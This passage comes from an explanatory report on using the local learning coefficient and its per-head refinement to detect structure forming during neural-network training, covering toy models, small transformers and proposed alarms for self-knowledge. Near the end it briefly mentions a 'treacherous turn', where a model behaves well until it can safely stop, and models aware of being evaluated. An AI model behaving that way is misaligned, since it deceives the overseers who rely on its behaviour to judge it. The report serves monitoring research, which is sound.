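| Pentagon, one constant guess | 5 | 0.062 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | 6 | 0.048 | 8.5 |

The exact LLC values come from counting free directions, along which the loss stays constant. At the hexagon, only one of the 18 directions is free, because rotating all the arrows together changes nothing. The other 17 contribute 1/2 each, for an LLC of 8.5. At the pentagon, the sixth arrow and its bias can also move without affecting the loss, as long as the arrow stays short and the bias negative. That frees three more directions and lowers the LLC to 7. A constant guess fixes those three directions again, because the sixth arrow must then have zero length and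 its bias must be exactly 1/12. This count fails for the squares because the curvature of the loss there depends on the side of approach, so Chen and colleagues had to rely on estimates.

The last two rows have the same LLC, although one network represents five features and the other six. A perfect measurement of the LLC could not tell them apart. So even in this toy model, a new feature does not always change the LLC.

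### Steps during training

To watch training move between these solutions, Chen and colleagues trained networks by SGD on 1,000 examples and estimated the LLC every 30 epochs. They started each run near a square, with a little noise added, so that it would be likely to pass through high-loss solutions. The loss curves had long plateaus separated by sudden drops, and each plateau matched a solution in the catalogue. In their main example, the network went through the first three solutions in the table in order, and the estimated LLC rose sharply each time the loss dropped.

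Most runs had no such drop. Chen and colleagues found a transition in seven of 30 runs with different random seeds, three of which reached the pentagon. In a second experiment, they started 400 runs from more varied settings. These runs also settled on plateaus at the catalogued losses, and the plateaus with lower loss had higher estimated LLCs.

The rise in the LLC fits the idea that training finds simple, inaccurate solutions first and more complex, accurate ones later. However, new structure does not always come with a rise in the LLC. In the modular-addition networks from the previous section, the estimated LLC peaked before the networks generalised, then fell. An alarm based on the LLC would therefore have to respond to both rises and falls.

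### Transitions with more data and transitions with more training

The jumps in the Bayesian posterior that singular learning theory predicts differ from the transitions in a training run. The posterior jumps when the number of examples n grows enough that most of the probability moves from the neighbourhood of one solution to that of another. In a training run, n is fixed, and a transition happens when the network's single parameter setting moves from one plateau to the next.

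For the pentagon and the hexagon, one can calculate where the posterior should switch. The hexagon has a loss lower by 0.02055 and an LLC higher by 1.5. Chen and colleagues also include a constant of 2.75, because the prior (the distribution before any data) favours small parameters and so counts against the hexagon's longer arrows. The two solutions are level when

0.02055 · n = 1.5 · log n + 2.75

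which gives n ≈ 601. Without the constant, the answer would be about 445, so the LLC and the loss alone give only a rough prediction. Chen and colleagues then sampled the posterior for ten random datasets at each of a range of sizes, and the hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples. This is a real success for the theory, which is strictly valid only in the limit of unlimited data. Below about 400 examples the samples became hard to classify, and Chen and colleagues advise against reading much into the comparison there.

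But no observed SGD run went from the pentagon to the hexagon, even with 1,000 examples, when most of the posterior probability lies near the hexagon. A region's posterior probability doesn't depend on whether SGD can reach it from another region, and a barrier of high loss may block the path. Even the algorithm that sampled the posterior had trouble moving between regions. At 4,000 examples, most of its chains started near the pentagon with a constant guess and rarely left.

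### Does one loss landscape explain both?

Chen and colleagues propose a more careful version of the 2023 agenda's conjecture that abrupt changes in training are Bayesian phase transitions. Under their Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, whenever training jumps from one solution to another, the posterior also transitions between the same two solutions at some number of examples. A posterior transition need not have a matching jump in training, so the missing step from pentagon to hexagon does not count against the hypothesis.

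A jump in training lowers the loss, and if the constant is ignored, a matching posterior transition exists only if the LLC rises. A jump that lowered both the loss and the LLC would therefore be a counterexample to the hypothesis. Chen and colleagues found none, although their analysis was inconclusive for two of the jumps between squares. Their evidence is mostly indirect, because the posterior transitions that would match the jumps they saw in training occur at small dataset sizes, where they distrust the samples. For example, they calculate that the transition from the square to the pentagon occurs at about 380 examples. The modular-addition networks might be a counterexample, since their loss on new examples and their estimated LLC both fell as they generalised. But it is unclear whether the memorising solution they moved away from is a critical point in the required sense.

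Vanessa Kosoy, the alignment researcher who reviewed *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, objected that nothing yet links this theory of ideal Bayesian inference to SGD. Ideal inference is computationally intractable, so she suggested extending the theory to a learning algorithm that can be run, such as a sampler that approaches the posterior over time, and looking for a geometric quantity that determines how long it takes. The chains stuck at 4,000 examples show why this time matters, since a theory of the final distribution does not predict whether a learner will reach it.

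The agenda, written before Kosoy's review, already contained an answer to her objection. It argues that the geometry of the loss landscape causes both kinds of transition, and that researchers had checked the details by hand in this toy model. This explains why the same polygons appear in both settings, since critical points slow SGD down and also attract posterior probability. It does not explain which jumps training will make, or when. Chen and colleagues write that there is no necessary relation between the two kinds of transition, so Kosoy's objection still holds for everything except the list of possible stopping places.

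Another objection applies even to a perfect Bayesian learner. The post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* points out that the approximation in singular learning theory (SLT) becomes exact only with unlimited data. With finite data, the error can be very large, perhaps exponentially large, in networks with many parameters. The theory's good prediction for a model with 18 parameters is therefore weak evidence about how well it would work for a language model.

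A detector would work if the structures before and after a jump had different LLCs and the estimator could measure the difference. This would be true even if the hypothesis were wrong and the posterior never made the same jump. The Bayesian theory matters mainly because it gives a reason to expect such differences in networks whose structure nobody can draw.

### A repetition with 20 seeds

In 2026 one author repeated the experiment and described the results in a forum post. The author trained 20 networks that differed only in their random seeds, at a sparsity of 0.7, and tracked the effective rank of W, a measure of how many dimensions the arrows use. In the textbook case, the effective rank plateaus at about 1.81 and then jumps to 2.00. About a quarter of the runs did this, and about one in five got permanently stuck in a worse solution.

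The low share of clean jumps is less surprising than the post suggests, because only seven of 30 runs in the original study had a transition. The models' small size may also partly explain it. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) trained much larger versions, including one with 10,000 features and 200 hidden dimensions, and repeated several settings with ten seeds each. The final loss varied too little between seeds for the differences to be visible in a plot, though the networks could still have reached similar losses by different routes.

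When a clean jump occurred in the 2026 repetition, the estimated LLC was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points of the same run, which supports the original finding. But features had begun to emerge much earlier, around step 700, and the LLC tracked the later jump in rank, so using it to date the features' emergence would have given too late a date. One possible reason is that early in training a network is still on a steep slope, where LLC estimates are least reliable.

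The author's main criticism of the LLC comes from comparing sparsity levels. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network keeps exactly two features, without superposition or a jump in rank. The author argues that the LLC should be fairly stable there if it tracks the formation of circuits, but its drift over training was about three times larger than at 0.7. The author concludes that the LLC mostly reflects general changes during training and is useful only to confirm what other measures show.

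Drift over a whole run may not be the right control, partly because a network at 0.3 still learns something. It starts from random arrows and ends with two features at right angles, as Elhage and colleagues found for dense data, so we should expect the LLC to change. The comparison therefore shows that the LLC changes without superposition, which is a weaker result than showing that it changes without any new structure.

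Second, each feature is active in 70% of the data at a sparsity of 0.3 but only 30% at 0.7, so an error in reconstructing it adds about 2.3 times as much to the average loss at 0.3. The loss landscape is therefore steeper at 0.3, which can raise the LLC estimate under fixed sampler settings even if the true LLC is the same. This effect alone could account for much of the threefold difference.

Most of the 20 networks at a sparsity of 0.7 never made a clean jump, and they would have been a better control because they had the same data and settings as those that did. If their LLC curves contained steps as large as those of the networks that jumped, the LLC would be a poor detector of jumps, while smooth curves would make the case for it much stronger. The post reports only the drift, doesn't state its sampler settings, and is one person's work, so it should count as a reason to run this comparison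 rather than as a refutation.

Still, the criticism matters in practice. Someone monitoring a large network has to decide which changes in the LLC curve are important without a drawing of the arrows to compare it with, and the size of a change is evidently a poor guide to its importance.

### Which conditions the toy case supports

The toy model gives good evidence that structure can form within a limited period of training, though it did so in only a minority of runs. It also shows that the LLC can detect such a change. However, the LLC missed the early emergence of features in the 2026 repetition, and it was no better than a constant guess at distinguishing a hexagon from a pentagon.

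Chen and colleagues could tell what a change in the LLC corresponded to only because they could look at the arrows. A rise of 1.5 in the LLC might mean that the network had gained a sixth feature, or only that it had a better guess for a feature it still did not represent. For self-knowledge or goals, researchers would need some other way to identify what had formed, which the LLC does not provide.

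The estimates are of mixed accuracy even at this size. With step sizes chosen by hand and failed chains discarded, Chen and colleagues estimated 7.7 for the pentagon and 9.0 for the hexagon, against true values of 7 and 8.5. The standard deviations between chains were 0.85 and 0.59, not much smaller than the difference of 1.5 between the two true values. During training they had to use fixed settings because they could not know which solution a run would visit next. Some estimates were then negative because the sampler moved from a high-loss solution to a better one. In a network with thousands of features, a difference of 1.5 would be a tiny fraction of the total and could easily be lost in this noise.

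Almost no one has tested whether the signal comes early enough to act on. Daniel Murfet, who co-wrote both the agenda and the toy-model study, commented under *Towards Developmental Interpretability* that the loss lags behind a transition and that the learning coefficient seemed to move earlier in this model. He said his experience was limited and that he did not know whether this would be early enough to catch a structure as it starts to form. The published curves cannot settle the question, because each point averages six measurements taken 30 epochs apart, and the averaging alone could produce a short lead.

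## Five stages in a small language model

There is no catalogue of solutions like the toy model's for a transformer trained on real text. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) instead uses the LLC to divide the training of two small transformers into stages, then searches each stage for changes in the models' predictions and internal structure.

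### Two models and a rule for drawing boundaries

The language model has about 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each, without the other processing layers that transformers usually have. It trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. Earlier research had found induction heads in models of this design, so Hoogland and colleagues knew at least one structure to look for.

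The other model has about 50,000 parameters and solves regression problems. Each problem is a list of up to eight pairs (x, y), where x is four random numbers and y is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The weights stay the same within a list but differ between lists, so the model has to work them out from earlier pairs to predict the next y. This is in-context learning, in which a model improves at a task by using information in its input, without any change to its parameters.

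To find the boundaries, Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC at many checkpoints, fitted a smooth curve, and calculated its slope against the logarithm of the training step. They placed a boundary wherever the slope was zero, or where it came closest to zero and fell below a chosen tolerance. The boundaries therefore depend on the tolerance, the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and the use of the logarithm. The logarithm matters because the LLC changes more slowly per step as training continues. The slope per step equals the slope against the logarithm divided by the step number, so with a fixed tolerance per step, most of late training would count as one long plateau.

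These checkpoints are not at minima of the loss. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a post that accompanied the research, calls applying the estimator to them "a slight sleight of hand". Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates by keeping the sampler close to each checkpoint, but they have no theory of why this works. Their working hypothesis is that the model is at a critical point for part of the data. The case for the boundaries therefore depends on whether other measurements change at the same times.

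### From bigrams to induction heads

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Main change found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Bigrams |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common n-grams, use of position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | None found |

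The LLC peaks at 6,500 steps and reaches a low point at 8,500. Changing the tolerance would not remove these two boundaries, but heavy smoothing might, because the LLC falls by only 1.57 between them. At 900 and 17,000 steps, the LLC briefly stops rising, and whether such a pause counts as a boundary depends on the tolerance. Hoogland and colleagues trained the model with five random seeds and found the first four stages every time, so the small dip is probably real.

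In LM1, the model learned bigrams, meaning it predicted each token from the one before it. Its predictions were closest to the bigram frequencies in the training data at around 900 steps, when its score was only 0.3 nats above the best possible value (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms).

The next improvement required the model to use the order of earlier tokens. Hoogland and colleagues tested this by setting the model's position information to zero. Until about 900 steps, this hardly changed the loss, but after that it made the model perform worse. This is the best match in the study, because two different measurements changed at the boundary. The pause may be unusually clear in this model because its vocabulary has only 5,000 tokens, and each bigram would be rarer in a larger vocabulary.

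During LM2, the model learned common sequences of three or four tokens, called n-grams or multigrams. For example, it learned to complete "Linux", which its vocabulary splits into three tokens. To rule out a general improvement, Hoogland and colleagues compared the loss on the last token of 1,000 common sequences with the loss at the same position in ordinary text. The model's advantage on the common sequences grew markedly.

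LM3 and LM4 cover most of the formation of the induction circuit. Suppose that a text contains the rare name "Mira Voss" and that "Mira" appears again later. The circuit predicts "Voss" in two steps:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at "Voss" attends to the token before it and adds to the activations at "Voss" the information that "Mira" came before.

2. In the second layer, an induction head at the later "Mira" looks for a position that "Mira" preceded, finds "Voss", and raises the probability that "Voss" comes next.

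The second head uses the first head's output, so this version of the circuit needs two layers. It also works for names that never occurred in the training data, which is why it matters for in-context learning.

Hoogland and colleagues measured the heads on sequences of random tokens, where memorised phrases don't help. In two first-layer heads, attention to the previous token rose during LM3 and LM4. In two second-layer heads, attention back to an earlier occurrence of the current token rose during LM4. The model also began to benefit more from long texts, as its loss on the 500th token fell relative to its loss on the 50th. This comparison is the usual measure of in-context learning in language models.

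The circuit's development does not match these stages exactly. Its heads began to write to and read from the same directions in activation space during LM2, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs had measurably changed, and no stage boundary marks when this began. The LLC also fell in LM3 while the previous-token heads were forming, although one might expect new structure to raise it. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the fall may be related to interactions between heads, but write in their post that it "remains mysterious".

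One can also explain these results without discrete stages. If a model learns several things in parallel, each at its own pace and some only after others, its LLC will level off whenever one large change is nearly complete and the next has barely begun. The stages would then be a useful summary of the run, but poor evidence that anything formed suddenly. Hoogland and colleagues expect larger models to change more gradually.

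Researchers also chose the labels afterwards. So much changes over thousands of training steps that anyone who looks for a change in a given stage will probably find one. A good control would be to draw boundaries at random and count how many of the same measurements change near them. If at least as many changed near the random boundaries as near the real ones, the matches would be weak evidence for the stages.

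An earlier version of the research, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), provides some independent support for the stage boundaries. It recorded the model's outputs on a fixed set of inputs throughout training, reduced them to three dimensions, and looked for sharp turns in the resulting path. The language model's path had two, at about 7,000 and 17,700 steps, close to the boundaries at 6,500 and 17,000. The other two boundaries had no matching turn. The agreement was looser in the regression model, where one turn came at 168,900 steps and the nearest boundaries were at 126,000 and 320,000.

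### The fifth stage

LM5 takes up two thirds of the training run. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in it, and their post calls it "final convergence". But the model was clearly still learning, since the loss fell by 0.34, almost as much as in LM4, when the induction heads formed. The loss fell only about a fifth as fast as it did in LM4.

The boundary at 17,000 steps has a reasonable interpretation, since the induction circuit was complete by then, but it gives no information about what came next. In three of the five seeds, the procedure also divided LM5 further, and nobody matched these extra boundaries to any change in the model. Hoogland and colleagues drew no conclusions from them because LLC estimates are noisy late in training.

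The extra boundaries may be noise. The model may also have made many small improvements, none large enough to stand out. Or it may have formed a structure that nobody had a way to measure, since the measurements in this study mostly came from earlier research on known structures. The results do not distinguish between these explanations, so researchers later returned to the same model with finer tools, first head by head and then with susceptibilities.

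Researchers knew the mechanism behind induction heads and could test for it directly. But nobody knows what a circuit for self-knowledge would look like, so if a boundary appeared when one formed, researchers might explain it no better than they could explain those in LM5.

### What the LLC adds to the loss and the Hessian

The language model's loss curve shows the boundaries between stages much less clearly than the LLC does. In the regression model, the loss clearly shows two of the four boundaries, at 1,000 and 40,000 steps.

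| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Main change found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Best prediction without context |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | In-context learning |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Less robust to unusual inputs |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Less robust to unusual inputs |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | None found |

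After 40,000 steps, the LLC fell by about 56, although the loss alone might have suggested that training was nearly finished. Over the same period, the model got worse at in-context learning when the numbers in x were much larger than usual, but its improving performance on typical inputs hid this decline. Many weights in its final normalisation layer also shrank to zero, so its answer came from only a few dimensions. Hoogland and colleagues think this explains part of the fall in the LLC, because many parameters no longer affected the output.

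This is the study's best example of what the LLC can add. The LLC showed that the model was still changing considerably when the loss had almost stopped moving, and the change affected behaviour on inputs outside the usual range. However, Hoogland and colleagues discovered that effect only by testing the model on such inputs.

Hoogland and colleagues also tracked the trace and the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, but only for the regression model. These measures of curvature did not reveal three of the four boundaries. Curvature and the LLC rose together at first, but at around 20,000 steps curvature began to fall while the LLC kept rising until 40,000. The LLC estimate was therefore not just a rescaled Hessian trace, as it would have been if the spring were too strong. Curvature might be better or worse at revealing boundaries in the language model.

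All five seeds of the regression model went through the same five stages. The rise of 3.56 in LR5 is still hard to interpret because estimates with different seeds had an average standard deviation of 4.2 over training.

### A solution that forms and later gives way

The stages so far mostly add something to the model, but a structure can also form and then disappear. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies the example from the first section, in which a transformer replaces a general solution with a memorising one.

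The regression problems are like those above, with eight numbers in each x and 16 pairs in each list, but the weights for each list come from a fixed set of M weight vectors, called tasks. A transformer with 2.65 million parameters can then predict y in two ways. The first is ridge regression, a standard method that fits the weights to the pairs seen so far and pulls them slightly towards zero. It works for any task, including new ones.

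Alternatively, the model can memorise the M tasks and average them, weighting each by how well it fits the earlier pairs. The ideal version gives a task with total squared error E a weight proportional to exp(−4E). A task with an E of 1 counts about 2% as much as one that fits perfectly. This method is more accurate on the training tasks, though its advantage shrinks as M grows, and it fails on new tasks.

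With only a few tasks, the models went straight to memorising. With 16 to 128 tasks, their loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose as they began to memorise. With 362 or more, they moved to ridge regression and stayed there.

Carroll and colleagues explain this by the trade-off between loss and LLC described in the first section, with ridge regression as the simpler solution and memorising as the more accurate one. Their LLC estimates largely support this explanation. The LLC of the memorising models rose with the number of tasks and overtook that of ridge regression at about the point where the temporary ridge solution began to appear.

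The explanation does not cover two results. The LLC of the memorising models stopped rising once there were more than 32 tasks, possibly because the models had only partly learned the method. In the Bayesian theory, models should eventually switch from ridge regression to memorising for any finite number of tasks, but those trained on 362 or more never did. Carroll and colleagues consider limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to learn, and a real difference between Bayesian inference and ordinary training, but reach no conclusion.

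These LLC estimates come from fully trained models. They help explain why one solution replaces another, but they do not show whether an LLC curve would have revealed the change as it happened.

A test in the middle of training may not describe the finished model. With 64 tasks, for example, a developer who tested the model at the right moment would have found that it handled new tasks well, but the finished model did not. If desirable goals can be temporary in the same way, confirming that they formed before situational awareness is not enough, and developers would have to keep checking that they are still there.

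### Looking back and predicting

Detecting a transition is different from predicting one, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, treats detecting transitions and forecasting model behaviour as separate topics. The evidence in this section is about detecting transitions in retrospect. Hoogland and colleagues analysed saved checkpoints and then looked for changes that matched the boundaries. Carroll and colleagues explained a pattern that earlier researchers had already observed. Neither group predicted that a particular structure would form at a particular time.

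Repeating the training with other seeds comes closest to a prediction. After seeing one run of the language model, a researcher could have forecast the first four stages of the next. But that forecast would rely on experience with an almost identical model, so the method would be little help to a developer who trains a very large model once, with new data and a new design.

The theory gives reason to expect stages in which the LLC falls, because a model can reduce the sum of its loss and complexity terms by lowering its LLC while the loss stays the same. It does not specify when these stages will occur or what will change during them.

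A live alarm would also face delays that a retrospective analysis can ignore. Fitting a smooth curve to the whole run uses later checkpoints to locate each boundary, and a pause is recognisable only after the curve has continued past it. If confirming a boundary took 20% more training steps, the delay would be 180 steps for the boundary at step 900 and 3,400 for the one at step 17,000.

A boundary also often marks the end of a change. The induction circuit was complete by 17,000 steps, so an alarm at that boundary would have come too late to prevent it. The previous boundary, at 8,500 steps, came before the induction heads had formed. An observer could have seen only the end of a small dip in the LLC there, with nothing to indicate that induction heads would follow.

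In a prospective test, researchers would first publish their procedure, including the sampler settings, the tolerance and a smoothing rule that uses only past checkpoints. They would also record which structure they expected, roughly when, and whether the LLC would rise or fall. During training, one team would announce stage boundaries from the LLC alone, while another team measured the structure directly without seeing the LLC.

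Induction heads would be a good first target because researchers already have accepted measurements for them. Researchers could change how often phrases repeat in the training text, which should make the heads form earlier, later or not at all, so that a forecast copied from previous runs would fail. The score should include missed transitions, false alarms and the amount of warning, and the LLC should have to outperform both the loss curve and randomly placed boundaries. False alarms matter a great deal because an alarm set off by every boundary in the language model would have sounded four times.

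The same design could test whether the LLC detects self-knowledge. Researchers would train several copies of a model and, from a secret step onwards, give some of them text about what they are and how they are being trained. Other copies would get the same amount of text on an unrelated subject. If the LLC curves changed in the same way in both groups, the LLC would have detected only that the data were new. A useful detector would have to pick out the copies that had learned about themselves before their answers to questions about their situation revealed it.

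## The refined coefficient of single attention heads

The LLC of a whole network is one number per checkpoint, so it does not show which part of the network changed or which kind of data the change affects. To compute the refined LLC (rLLC), researchers vary the parameters of one component and freeze the rest. They can also compute the loss on a dataset of their choice instead of the training data. The choice of dataset is more interesting for a warning system, because using text about being a model in training or under test might make the rLLC respond specifically to self-knowledge.

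### Choosing the weights and the data

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced both refinements. Take a checkpoint w* and split its parameters into v*, which belong to a component C, and u*, which are all the others. Write L_D for the average loss on a dataset D. The rLLC is again the exponent that describes how fast the volume of low-loss settings shrinks with ε, but now only v moves and only D counts:

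V(ε; C, D) = volume of the settings v near v* with L_D(u*, v) − L_D(u*, v*) < ε

The estimator changes in the same two places:

λ̂(C, D) = a · ( average of L_D(u*, v) over the draws − L_D(u*, v*) )

In practice, SGLD computes gradients on D and updates only the parameters in C. If C is the whole network and D is the training data, the result is the ordinary LLC.

The rLLCs of the parts need not add up to the LLC of the whole. Three two-parameter losses, each with a minimum at u = v = 0, illustrate the possible cases.

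| Loss | u alone | v alone | Sum | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| (u + v)² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| u²v² | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The values add up for u² + v² because the loss splits into separate terms. With v frozen at zero, (u + v)² becomes u², so each parameter seems fully constrained, but when both can move, only their sum is constrained. The difference comes from 2uv, which contains both parameters and is an example of what Ji and colleagues call mixed terms. For u²v², freezing either parameter at zero makes the loss zero whatever the other's value, so neither seems to matter until both move.

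(u + v)² is like two heads in a network that can compensate for each other, and u²v² is like two heads that affect the output only in combination. A low rLLC for one head therefore doesn't prove the head is unimportant. If self-knowledge depended on many heads working together, head-by-head estimates could miss much of it.

### Sixteen heads and their types

Wang and colleagues applied the rLLC to the two-layer language model from the previous section, using the same training run. The model has 16 attention heads with about 33,000 parameters each. Their plotted estimates stay below about 80 for heads in the first layer and 50 for heads in the second, whereas half of a head's parameter count is over 16,000.

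To check whether the rLLC reflects what a head does, Wang and colleagues labeled the heads without using it. They used attention patterns to identify two previous-token heads and one current-token head (which attends almost entirely to the token it is processing) in the first layer, and two induction heads in the second. They also replaced each head's output with its average and collected the 1,000 predictions that worsened most. For the other 11 heads, most of these predictions completed common phrases or closed brackets, so they called those heads multigram heads.

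The rLLC curves of the heads in each layer start out similar and then separate by type. Wang and colleagues ran four clustering algorithms on each head's rLLC curves for the Pile and for computer code. With two clusters in the second layer, three of the algorithms separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. With three clusters in the first layer, two algorithms reproduced the types exactly. The other two split up the multigram heads and grouped the current-token head with the previous-token heads.

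For clusters of these sizes, a random division would have a 1 in 28 chance of matching the types in the second layer and a 1 in 168 chance in the first. The matches are therefore unlikely to be luck, although Wang and colleagues chose the number of clusters by eye.

Two of three additional models, trained with different random seeds, developed only one induction head and one previous-token head. Clusters fitted to the original run still identified the induction heads in all three models but misclassified some heads in the first layer. In one model, the clusters grouped an extra head with the current-token head.

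Some of these repeated runs lacked the slight fall in whole-model LLC that marks the third stage, although Hoogland and colleagues had found the stage in all five of their seeds. But the rLLCs of the multigram heads began to fall after the second stage in every run. A fall in some heads can offset a rise in others, so the rLLC may show a regular change that the whole-model curve sometimes does not show.

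In this model, the multigram heads with higher final rLLCs had memorised more distinct phrases. Heads that a short rule can describe, such as induction or bracket-matching heads, had lower rLLCs. This fits the idea that the rLLC measures how much information a head's parameters contain, and it will matter for any attempt to measure self-knowledge.

At the end of training, the rLLC ranks the heads in nearly the same order as ordinary ablation, which measures how much the loss rises when a head's output is swapped for its output on another text. Ablation also takes less compute. Wang and colleagues used four chains of 200 draws per head, so measuring the rLLC of all 16 heads at one checkpoint takes 12,800 gradient steps. Measuring four checkpoints takes about as many steps as the whole training run of 50,000. The main reason to use the rLLC is its curves over time, where one of the induction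 heads stands out more clearly than it does under ablation.

### What code data picked out

Programmers reuse variable names and syntax, so code contains many repeated sequences, which induction heads help predict. Code contains fewer of the phrases that multigram heads memorise from news and other prose. Wang and colleagues therefore correctly predicted that switching the dataset from the Pile to code would raise the rLLC of the induction heads and lower that of the second-layer multigram heads.

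The switch also separated the two induction heads, whose final rLLCs on the Pile were nearly identical. One had a much higher rLLC on code, which suggested that it specialised in patterns common there. Ablation supported this, as removing that head did the most damage to predictions of repeated sequences with punctuation and special characters, while the other head mattered more for ordinary language.

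In the code curves, the rLLC of the code-leaning head also peaked several thousand steps after that of the other head. To check whether these peaks marked when the heads formed, Wang and colleagues ablated one head at a time and tracked how much the model still benefited from long texts. When they removed either head, the remaining improvement coincided with the peak in the other head's curve. This is good evidence that a well-chosen dataset can help show when a known structure forms in a single component.

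The same comparison worked in Pythia-70M, an open model with 70 million parameters. The change in rLLC between the Pile and code distinguished the model's one previous-token head and, with one exception, its induction heads. Researchers have since made component estimates in a billion-parameter model.

Other datasets were much less informative. Wang and colleagues estimated the LLC of the whole model on simple stories, Wikipedia articles, scientific abstracts and several human languages. The curves looked like the original shifted up or down. Among the sciences, mathematics abstracts gave the highest values, followed by computer science, physics and economics, but the stages remained much the same. Only programming languages clearly changed the curve's shape.

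Code differs from prose in form as well as subject, and its repetitions explain much of the result. A dataset that differs from the Pile only in subject, such as articles about AI, might therefore produce another shifted copy. Estimates for single heads could be more sensitive than estimates for the whole model, but these results give little reason to expect that changing only the topic would be enough.

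### Finding the multigram circuit

The rLLC also helped Wang and colleagues find a circuit that nobody had described before. They started from the observation that the two-layer model behaves like a one-layer model until around the third stage. They reasoned that if its layers then began to handle more complicated phrases together, the heads might lose some of the simple phrases they had memorised.

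To test this, they trained a separate one-layer transformer and used its predictions as the data. The loss then measured how much the two-layer model's predictions differed from the one-layer model's, so the rLLC reflected how much each head contributed to patterns that a single layer can handle. From the third stage, this rLLC fell in the first-layer multigram heads while still rising in the second-layer ones. The fall was surprising because ablations suggested that the first-layer multigram heads worked on common phrases throughout training, rather than changing roles as the future induction heads did.

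Ablations at 8,500 steps and at the end of training showed that two first-layer heads had changed function. One at first helped complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transformation". By the end, removing it mainly damaged predictions of closing brackets and quotation marks, which a second-layer head also specialised in. The other at first helped predict "ago" in phrases such as "years ago". By the end, a second-layer head that had shown no sign of involvement earlier did this instead.

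This suggested that the first-layer heads had begun to supply information to the second layer. Wang and colleagues checked the connection as follows:

1. They replaced the outputs of the first-layer multigram heads with their averages and recorded what the second-layer bracket head then produced.

2. They ran the model again with every head intact, but inserted the recorded output of the bracket head.

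3. They measured the loss on closing brackets in artificial sentences. Any increase had to come from the information that the bracket head would normally have received from those first-layer heads.

For nested brackets, such as a quotation inside parentheses, the loss began to rise at the point in training where the rLLC curves had suggested the change of roles occurred. For simple parentheses, the effect was small by the end of training. The second-layer multigram heads also increasingly read from the directions in activation space that the first-layer heads wrote to. These results are convincing evidence of a circuit that helps with nested brackets, although the direct test covered only one second-layer head.

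Hoogland told Filan (2024) in *38.2*, an AXRP podcast interview, that the apparent movement of information between layers was the kind of signal that can start an investigation, and that the team still used ablations to verify the coordination. The signal also depended on a good guess by Wang and colleagues, who chose a one-layer model for comparison because they suspected that cooperation between layers would displace simpler patterns. An engineer without that suspicion would have had no reason to choose this dataset.

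### From code to self-knowledge

To detect self-knowledge in the same way, researchers would replace code with text about being a model in training or under test, and look for heads whose rLLC rises on it. No published study appears to have done this. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) studied a related measurement using 13 subsets of the Pile, including code, scientific papers and legal documents. The closest idea is in a LOGML summer school project outline, *Singular learning theory for LLM interpretability and alignment*, which suggests comparing LLC curves with how easily users can talk a model out of its safety training. In the interview with Filan, Hoogland expressed hope of someday detecting a planned "treacherous turn", in which a model behaves well until it can safely stop.

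The main obstacle is that text about AI is full of recurring phrases such as "large language model" and "training data", and memorised phrases are what raised the rLLC of the multigram heads. A head that had learned to complete "as a large language model" would probably have a higher rLLC on such text, even if the model did not connect the phrase with itself. Uuk and colleagues raise the same problem for behavioural tests, where a model that describes its own behaviour accurately may be repeating a learned response template.

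Format could also produce a false signal. Test questions often repeat the same layout and answer labels, so they might raise the rLLC of induction heads for the same reason that code does. Researchers could start with the contrasting sets of test prompts and real-use prompts in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), but they would first have to match the two sets for layout, since probes for evaluation awareness can respond to format alone.

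The texts must also be equally difficult, because a steeper loss can raise the estimate even when the true value stays the same.

A checkpoint close to a minimum for the training data may still be on a slope for the chosen text, which lowers the estimate. The estimate would then rise as the model learned the text, and an observer could mistake the rise for new structure. Measuring departures from the checkpoint's own predictions, as Ji and colleagues do, removes the slope but not the problems of vocabulary and format.

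Researchers could control for all of these by varying only which AI system the text is about. They could invent two systems, Larch and Rowan, and write equally long and difficult documents about each. They would train every copy of a model on both sets, but teach half of the copies that they are Larch and the other half that they are Rowan. Both names would appear equally often. If a head's rLLC were higher on the Larch documents in the Larch copies and on the Rowan documents in the Rowan copies, general vocabulary about AI could not explain the difference.

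Even this would show only that the model processes text about itself differently. Situational awareness also includes the ability to act on knowledge about itself. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a closer test, where a prompt tells the model to respond in German if it is an AI and in English if it is not. To answer correctly, the model has to apply a fact to itself. A dataset of many such instructions, with varied languages and conditions, would be harder to master by memorising phrases.

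An alarm based on these prompts would not suit every stage of training, however. During pretraining, a model learns to continue text by many different authors, so "you" in a prompt has no fixed connection to the model, and an English reply may be the most likely continuation. The correct answer is well defined only after developers have trained the model to reply as an assistant. The alarm could therefore go off when the model learns its role as an assistant, even if it had learned most of the relevant facts about AI much earlier.

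### Why goals are harder

Researchers can test a model's self-knowledge by checking its answers against true statements about it. Goals are harder to check because two models with different goals may act identically on all the training data, as coin-seeking and right-moving agents would in CoinRun.

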